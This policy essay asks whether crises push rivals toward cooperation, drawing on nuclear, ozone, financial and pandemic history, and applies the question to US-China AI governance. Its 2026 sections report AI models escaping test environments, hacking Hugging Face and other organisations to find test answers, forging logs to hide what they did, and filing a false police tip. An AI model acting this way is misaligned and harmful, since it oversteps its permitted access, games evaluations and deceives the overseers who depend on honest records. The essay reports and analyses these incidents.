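| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 infected computers in 100 countries within a day | None | No treaty |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | More than 7 million recorded deaths, and probably 19 to 36 million in all | Over 5 years | A treaty with no direct means of enforcement |

The size of the harm does not predict the response. The missile crisis killed almost nobody and led to two agreements within a year. The quickest agreements in the table were mostly promises to communicate. Governments took longer to accept limits on themselves or their companies, or had already been negotiating those limits before the crisis.

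### Three nuclear accidents

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 140,000 people left their homes, but no significant radiation reached another country. American regulators could fix most of the problems by themselves. The US nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began to send safety reviewers to countries that invited them. These measures were voluntary, but they proved useful after Chernobyl, when nuclear operators around the world modeled a new association on the American inspection body.

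The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl explosion until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. No treaty had required it to warn its neighbors, and no country could fix that alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had members from both Cold War blocs, as well as nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. On 26 September 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring such warnings, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

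The two 1986 conventions covered what countries should do after a nuclear accident, not how they should build or run reactors. They are the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on. The notification convention requires a country to report any accident that might send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety, but the published terms of the American-Chinese channel do not define which incidents a country must report.

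Severe accidents do not always produce treaties. After Fukushima, governments agreed only on a voluntary plan, even though the cause was clear, the accident received the highest possible rating, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had 25 more years of experience than it had at the time of Chernobyl. One likely reason is that most of the damage was in Japan. Another is that governments already had a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents, so the problem looked partly solved. If the second reason is right, a modest agreement after one crisis can reduce the pressure for a stronger one after the next.

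### The missile crisis and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis is the best example of military rivals cooperating after a scare. Slow communication during the crisis had shown both governments how easily a misunderstanding could start a war, and on 20 June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, according to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*.

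Six weeks later they signed the test ban with Britain. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, call it the first agreement negotiated to regulate the nuclear competition between the two powers. The crisis had revived talks that had begun before it. Negotiators made the treaty easier to accept by leaving out underground tests, so neither side needed to inspect sites on the other's territory, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

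Coe and Vaynman found that rivals in arms control mostly limit what they can monitor from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union followed this pattern. Even the fear of nuclear war did not persuade them to open their test sites. They moved their tests underground and kept adding to their arsenals, and they did not sign a treaty capping their long-range missiles until 1972. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would cover very large data centers, which satellites can see, and leave out research inside laboratories.

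### Was the ozone hole a crisis?

People often tell the story of the ozone layer as alarm followed by action. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the chemicals that destroy ozone. A NASA scientist quoted by Kuthunur on History.com said people "only had to look at a picture" to see what was happening.

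In testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), the chief American negotiator described the treaty as a precaution against a danger that scientists had only predicted, "not a response to harmful developments or events". He said that during the talks most scientists treated the ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, because it did not fit their models and measurements elsewhere showed no significant loss of ozone. Firm proof came in March 1988, six months after the negotiators had finished.

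The dates partly support Benedick. Twenty-eight countries had signed a framework agreement in March 1985, about a month before the British findings appeared. But the ozone hole may have influenced politicians and voters who did not follow atmospheric modelling, and proof of the damage later helped governments tighten the treaty, expanding its list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

Benedick gives most of the credit for the Montreal Protocol to scientists from many countries, who built up a shared body of evidence before the governments agreed. This history supports panels such as the UN's scientific panel on AI and gives little reason to wait for a disaster. Some of the conditions will be hard to repeat, because the main dispute was between the United States and a European Community that was protecting its chemical companies, and no one expected the chemicals to give them a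 decisive advantage in war.

### Banks, ransomware and a virus

Chatham House compares three more recent crises. In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, and specialists understood how the losses were spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, made the group their main forum for economic cooperation. They replaced a weak monitoring body with the Financial Stability Board, and bank supervisors wrote Basel III, rules that require banks to hold more capital against losses. Poorer countries had little say in these rules, though many had suffered from the crisis.

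WannaCry was a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. A security researcher stopped it within a day by registering a web address. Britain then reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. No institution was responsible for handling such an attack, and the culprits were hackers with links to North Korea, which was unlikely to join an agreement against them.

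COVID-19 harmed every major power, and the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate a response. But it could not enforce anything, and governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. Countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States. They left open how to share samples of dangerous germs. Scientists cooperated much better than governments did, exchanging genetic data on the virus almost as soon as they had it.

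### What the successful cases had in common

Chatham House concludes that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions:

- The harm hit the major powers about equally.
- Institutions that could coordinate a response already existed.
- Experts agreed on the cause.
- A few officials had the authority to act quickly.

The nuclear and ozone cases suggest that it also helps to have a solution ready in advance. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before anyone needs them. An American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced some of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, was fully drafted years before governments agreed to the phase-down at Kigali in 2016. For AI, a draft could specify which incidents it covers, who investigates them and what each side has to disclose.

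These conditions are sensible advice for anyone preparing for a crisis, but they don't cleanly separate the crises that led to cooperation from those that didn't. Chernobyl did by far the most damage in the Soviet Union, yet the conventions still followed. COVID-19 met the condition of shared harm better than Chernobyl did, and an institution already existed to deal with it. Chatham House discounts that institution because it was weak, which may be right, but that judgment is easy to make after the institution has failed.

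Chatham House's advice also seems inconsistent. It concludes from the financial crisis that a shock to all the major powers offers the best prospect of comprehensive rules, and from WannaCry that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption. Both could be true if narrow crises lead to quick practical help and broad ones lead to new rules, but a government would then have to know which of the two outcomes it wants.

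### How much can eight cases prove?

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. An established agency usually comes with trusted experts and draft proposals, so it is hard to tell which of the three led to cooperation. The people who chose these cases also already knew how each had ended.

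Larger studies are less encouraging. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. It found no link between suffering more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other natural disasters than usual and later improving policies for reducing disaster risk. If anything, countries hit harder than usual improved their policies slightly less. For example, policies changed little in both Australia, where the death toll from these disasters was nearly three times the long-term average, and Canada, where it was less than half the average.

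About three quarters of the countries reported better policies over the period, whatever their experience of disasters. A researcher who picked a country after a disaster and looked for reforms would therefore usually have found some, and might have credited them to the disaster. Case studies of single crises can make the same mistake. The study is limited because governments graded themselves and it covered national policy, not treaties. An average over ordinary floods and storms could also hide the effect of a rare event like Chernobyl.

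Research on "disaster diplomacy" examines whether disasters, including earthquakes, floods, train crashes and poisonings, lead enemies to cooperate. Kelman, Gaillard and Klimesova (2016), in *Disaster Diplomacy for Asia and the Middle East*, report that no case study has found a disaster that created a new diplomatic effort, though disasters sometimes sped up an existing one, typically for weeks or months. In the Philippines, the army and communist rebels agreed to ceasefires when the Bulusan volcano erupted in 2006 and 2010, but only while the eruptions lasted.

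The test ban and the Chernobyl conventions fit this finding, since the talks for the first and the agency for the second already existed. So for the United States and China, the quality of dialogue before an accident may matter as much as the accident's size. A channel that officials have used for minor incidents will be easier to build on than one described only in a fact sheet.

### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

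A warning shot is supposed to work by convincing rivals that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that convincing them of this will not slow a race to artificial general intelligence, because the disaster would hit the loser as hard as the winner.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI first. The AI is worth V to the winner and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

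- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large the loss from a disaster would be.

Suppose the AI is worth 20 and costs 8 to deploy, a disaster costs 100, and the chance of safety is 80%. The leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, so both players rush to lead. Now a warning shot convinces them that a disaster would cost 200. The leader's expected loss rises to 32 and the follower's to 40. Leading is still better by 8, so both still rush to lead. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AI values at which players deploy even though they expect a loss. Here, that region runs from 10 to 35 before the warning shot and from 10 to 60 afterwards.

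The result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway and at the same risk. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. Adding one number to the model, the chance that the rival also holds back, shows how much this matters. If both hold back, there is no prize and no disaster. The table gives the value that the AI must exceed before a player deploys it:

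| Chance that the rival also holds back | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Tan's model) | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 35 |
| 100% | 35 | 60 |

The warning shot has an effect in every row except the top one. When the AI is worth 20, a player holds back before the warning shot if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. After the warning shot, a 20% chance is enough. This agrees with the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, in which one side's restraint can lower the risk and a greater danger makes joint restraint easier.

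Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues reach the opposite result, and attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues model countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan's players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. A crisis might therefore help only while each side still thinks the other could stop. It would help more if the two governments visibly slowed down together in the following weeks, because that would change what each expects of the other.

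Rivals would also learn something from a real accident about how likely a disaster is, not only how bad it would be. In Tan's model, the likelihood does affect the decision to deploy. If the accident cut the players' estimate of safety from 80% to 50%, the value at which they deploy would rise from 10 to 16. The effect is small when deployment costs little compared with the prize, as it probably would for AGI.

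The model also shows how a warning shot could speed up the race. Suppose each player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, though at most one of them can be right. Each then has a further reason to be first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and it grows with the harm a disaster would do. If that harm is 100, a player deploys once the AI is worth 3.75 instead of 10. If it is 200, the player deploys even if the AI is worth nothing to it, just to keep the rival from going first.

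Tan thinks a warning shot would help if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose. One option is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With the original numbers, a share of about 42% would remove the reason to deploy too early. Another option is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate. Under Tan's formula, the deposit would be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still discourage haste. Either measure would need a regulator or treaty with power over both players, so the crisis would first have to bring about enough cooperation to create one.

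### How a crisis can backfire

Governments often look for someone to blame after a disaster. Kelman and colleagues describe how the Philippine government accused rebels of illegal logging after landslides in 2004, while the rebels blamed the government for allowing commercial logging and mining. Neither side dealt with the bare slopes. Blame is even more tempting when the cause is uncertain, as with COVID-19. An AI accident could be hard to trace because investigators might have to decide whether the developer, the user or an attacker was responsible.

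A government that expects blame for an accident has a reason to hide it. The Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for long because the fallout drifted over Sweden. If staff at a military laboratory lost control of an AI model and then contained it, other countries might never know. A duty to report works best for accidents that others would discover anyway, so an AI agreement would need to reward governments for reporting the rest, such as with technical help or a promise not to impose sanctions.

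Some crises push rivals to race instead of cooperating. The essay *Warning shots* notes that before October 1957 most Americans were only vaguely aware of Soviet advances, including a hydrogen bomb and a test of a long-range missile. Sputnik then frightened them, although a US admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", and led to a crash program and a space race. Unlike Chernobyl, which was a rival's failure, Sputnik alarmed Americans because a rival had succeeded. A Chinese model that suddenly outperformed every American one would probably have the same effect as Sputnik, even if it also showed how dangerous AI had become.

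A crisis can also lead to the wrong policy, because the people with a plan ready may have made it for another purpose. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the September 11 attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks as an occasion to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected to them. After COVID-19, by contrast, governments did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought a laboratory leak was possible. The book calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and its website raises the concern that if a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI, companies would present better AI as the defense.

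Finally, people get used to small failures. According to the same website, most reports of AI models lying or trying to escape in tests have caused little alarm, though many people would once have expected more. Each new report is only slightly worse than the last, so none seems to call for a new response. Chesterman sees a similar problem with climate change, where scientists largely agree on the danger but it grows too slowly to force governments to act.

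Small failures may not come before a large one. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on the ozone layer. Above that level, the ozone began to collapse every spring. American and Japanese satellites had been measuring the ozone all along, but their computers were programmed to reject readings that low as errors.

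## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring rivals closer together?

In July 2026, AI models broke into another company's computers without being told to, and American developers kept finding similar cases over the following months. The incidents did little lasting harm but made a larger danger clear, so the rest of the year is a test of whether such a warning brings rivals together. Rival companies asked for help in preparing a slowdown, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but much of this had begun before July.

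### What the models did, and what they harmed

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets.

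Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. The models left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and said it had found nothing else as severe.

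Later findings made the incident look worse. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story from 5 September, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by forging logs. In the spring, another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for AI agents.

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three break-ins by the next. It tried to contact the three affected organizations on 27 July, reached two of them, and went public on 30 July. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs, so a developer that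 didn't look would probably not have noticed.

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked into another company during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had done the same.

The British AI Security Institute also tested seven models and listed 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the tests allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive, and it found no evidence of harm outside the tests.

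The cases that came to light in the autumn were smaller. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, found failed attempts to hack a US Education Department website and Canada's national library and archives. It traced the American attempt to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, but was not confident about the Canadian one.

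### Companies respond before governments

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. It had 1,134 signers on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

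The signers did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said many of those he had talked to did not want a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a neutral body to check that everyone did.

Support was also uneven across labs. On the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). Hardly anyone from SpaceX's xAI had signed. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

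Pressure on the companies grew in September. The sponsors of the state AI safety laws described the incidents as a "warning shot" and called for a common limit on pace, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published his plan for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed it.

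Reuters reported that the US government had floated a much lighter arrangement, in which it would ask American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The report relies on one anonymous source, and a White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

Self-policing would need no treaty or inspectors, so it would be easy for both governments to accept. But it would rely on companies that had just failed to contain their own tests. It would also require American labs to share security information with Chinese companies that Washington was accusing of copying American models. The terms that the two governments published after the September summit don't mention self-policing.

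Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for the incident line before Trump and Xi met.

The UN responded last, on 23 November, when Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't require any government to take part.

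### How much did the incidents cause?

A response that follows an incident may have been coming anyway. Each of the main responses had a forerunner:

| Response after 21 July | What was already under way |
|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Trump and Xi had agreed in May to new talks on AI safety |
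| American concern about AI-directed cyberattacks | Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do |
| The UN call for a framework | The UN's forum on AI governance had already met in early July |

The May agreement is the most important of these. On 11 July, ten days before OpenAI's disclosure, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments would hold the talks but had announced few details. The incidents therefore can't explain why the talks took place.

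The incidents may explain part of the agenda for the talks. By September, the American agenda included cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and the summit produced a channel for incidents. But Mythos had also alarmed both governments about hacking, so the agenda might have been much the same without the Hugging Face incident. To separate the two causes, historians would need drafts of the American proposals from before 21 July.

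The American government had also started restricting models before the break-in. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials imposed these restrictions because of what the models could do, not in response to an accident.

The incidents probably influenced companies more. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach that had affected him "viscerally", according to Axios, and soon afterwards told reporters he had talked to the White House about the need to slow AI. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic searched its records within two days of the disclosure. However, *Pacing the Frontier* is about AI that automates AI research, which had worried many of the signers for months, and its main text does not mention Hugging Face.

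On 24 July, three days after the disclosure, an industry letter defended models with public weights, so not all companies were moving toward restraint. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Willison notes that it responded by calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. So Anthropic still treated China as a rival after the incidents.

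This record fits research on disaster diplomacy, which has found that disasters sometimes speed up existing efforts but has not found that they create new ones. The 2026 incidents are a weak test of the claim that a catastrophe would produce binding rules, because none of them came close to being one.

### Which conditions were missing?

Three of Chatham House's four conditions (shared harm, a clear cause and existing institutions) help explain why the response was so limited. The fourth, officials' authority to act quickly, was hardly the obstacle, since Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn. It is more useful to ask whether the two leaders wanted the same thing.

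| Condition | Present in 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | No | Little damage, and no named victim in China |
| Clear cause | Partly | Agreement on what the models did, but not on what it meant |
| Existing institutions | Partly | Good testers in a few countries, but no working US-China channel |
| Aligned interests | Only on a narrow point | Both wanted to avoid cyberattacks, but not to accept limits |

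Most of the cost fell on American companies. The best-documented victim was an American company attacked by another American company's models, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the episode was costing OpenAI millions. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an American problem, much like Three Mile Island.

Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but people disagreed about why. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, said that it happened only because OpenAI had turned the safeguards off, and that it was not a case of AI "going rogue on its own". Others attributed it to the models' tendency to go to extreme lengths to finish a task. If Soltan is right, each company can fix the problem by isolating its tests better. If the problem is the models' goals, Chinese developers will probably run into it too, which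 gives the United States and China something to work on together.

Soltan made the comment to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Its article *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) presented the incidents as failures by American companies and devoted a section to "suspicions of commercial hype". Most of the skeptics it quoted about the break-ins were British. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

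OpenAI did not stage the event for publicity, since Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A company seeking publicity would also be unlikely to choose an event that forced it to pause training. The suspicion has some basis, though, because OpenAI's disclosure described the models' hacking ability as state-of-the-art. Xinhua itself concluded that the incidents showed a need for stronger safety regulation, whatever the companies' motives, but its framing made it easy for Chinese readers to conclude that the regulation should apply to Americans.

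The British institute could test seven models quickly because it already had the staff and access. OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what its models had done. No comparable body could investigate on behalf of both the US and Chinese governments, which had no channel for AI incidents until after their September summit.

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). Ten days later he met Xi, and the two governments agreed on the incident channel. These positions are compatible, since someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still want to hear from the other government when a foreign AI model breaks into a bank. But Trump's remark does suggest that the incidents had not persuaded him of the danger that justifies binding limits.

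Trump had not changed course either by 19 November, the day of the second meeting with Xi. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In early September the United States had also urged the G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. Any American president has an economic reason to be cautious about a slowdown, because roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

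Even American support for talks with China was partly competitive. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue would show Washington where China was going with AI. Without it, Chu asked, how could the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"? If Chinese officials think this is the purpose of the talks, they will probably report only accidents that Americans would find out about anyway.

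### Deciding which incidents to report

An incident channel is of little use if each government decides for itself, in the middle of a crisis, what counts as an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose criteria that governments could agree on beforehand. An incident goes through them in order:

1. Did AI help cause it, and how sure are we?
2. Is it excluded, for example because existing rules exempt military AI?
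3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough to escalate, even if nobody has been harmed yet.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that officials should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
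7. Did it do permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that others share?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries have to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, using the law as it stood in April 2026:

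| Test incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used AI to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of an image generator made sexualized deepfakes, up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users across several companies showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
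| Police stopped an alleged ricin plot, but AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| A developer allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites fed propaganda into the training data of chatbots | Escalate |

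The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, and less well for harm that builds up slowly. No single deepfake would have justified an international response, but the fourth criterion let the researchers count deepfakes together. Psychological harm from chatbots is continuous, so it would trigger the alarm permanently. For such harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments agree on a normal level and report only unusual increases, as banks do with fraud.

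The Hugging Face break-in happened after the test, but it would fit well as an eleventh case. The models left their environment and attacked an outside company, so the third criterion would probably apply, and governments would escalate without waiting to add up the damage. This isn't certain, because the agent that attacked the programmer was also acting on its own, and that case received only an alert. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge some cases differently, so two rival governments could too.

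Existing laws are less suited to a near miss. One of the main thresholds in California's SB 53 is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act also generally requires harm to have occurred. SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which might cover the forged logs. But if OpenAI's models had behaved just as dangerously without deceiving anyone, that exception would not have applied.

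Two of the discarded cases show that an American-Chinese agreement would have to cover attacks whose cause is not yet known. Gomez and colleagues dismissed the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but in the first hours of a real attack nobody may know whether it was. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not publicly identify the agent as its own until five days after Hugging Face's notice. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those days suspecting sabotage. A useful rule would therefore require a preliminary warning before the cause is certain and allow the warning to be withdrawn.

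Military AI is a harder case because the proposed criteria follow the exemptions that countries already give their armed forces. Yet accidents with military models are the most likely to look like acts of war. The United States and China could keep military systems outside their common safety rules and still agree to report any that escape, since a warning need not reveal how the system works.

Gomez and colleagues also note that developers usually see the danger first and have the least reason to report it. Good criteria for governments won't help a government that doesn't know about the danger. Washington would need to require American companies to report it promptly, and China would need to require the same of Chinese companies. The Canadian case shows why the requirement needs a deadline. Transluce reported the first attempted hack to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months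 after it happened on 28 May.

### A channel that works before it is needed

Governments can prepare for an AI disaster even if they disagree about how likely one is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) examines what a government would need to be able to do in a range of AI crises, including cyberattacks and loss of control. It then compares several strategies, such as preparing only for the worst case or choosing whatever would help in most cases. International joint action ranks near the top under most of these strategies.

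This was a small pilot. The researchers had rated only 13 of 65 possible capabilities, each at most twice, and did most of the rating themselves. More usefully, they found that governments could rarely assemble a capability in time once a crisis had started. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any of them could ruin the response. Several things would have to work, including a channel, the legal power to shut a model down, and people who knew how to do it.

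The result matters for the United States and China because disagreement over where a danger threshold lies can block joint action. Trump and Xi could agree on who would handle a call about an attack without agreeing on the chance of extinction. They could name a responsible office in each country, set a deadline for the first call, and require the caller to say which systems are affected, whether the attack is still going on, and whether the government ordered it.

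The two offices could then rehearse with a case from 2026. American officials would play out the Hugging Face break-in with a Chinese company as the victim, and Chinese officials would play it out with an American one. Both would learn whether they could reach the right people at night, whether a developer would tell its government the truth within hours, and what evidence the other side would need to believe that the break-in was an accident.
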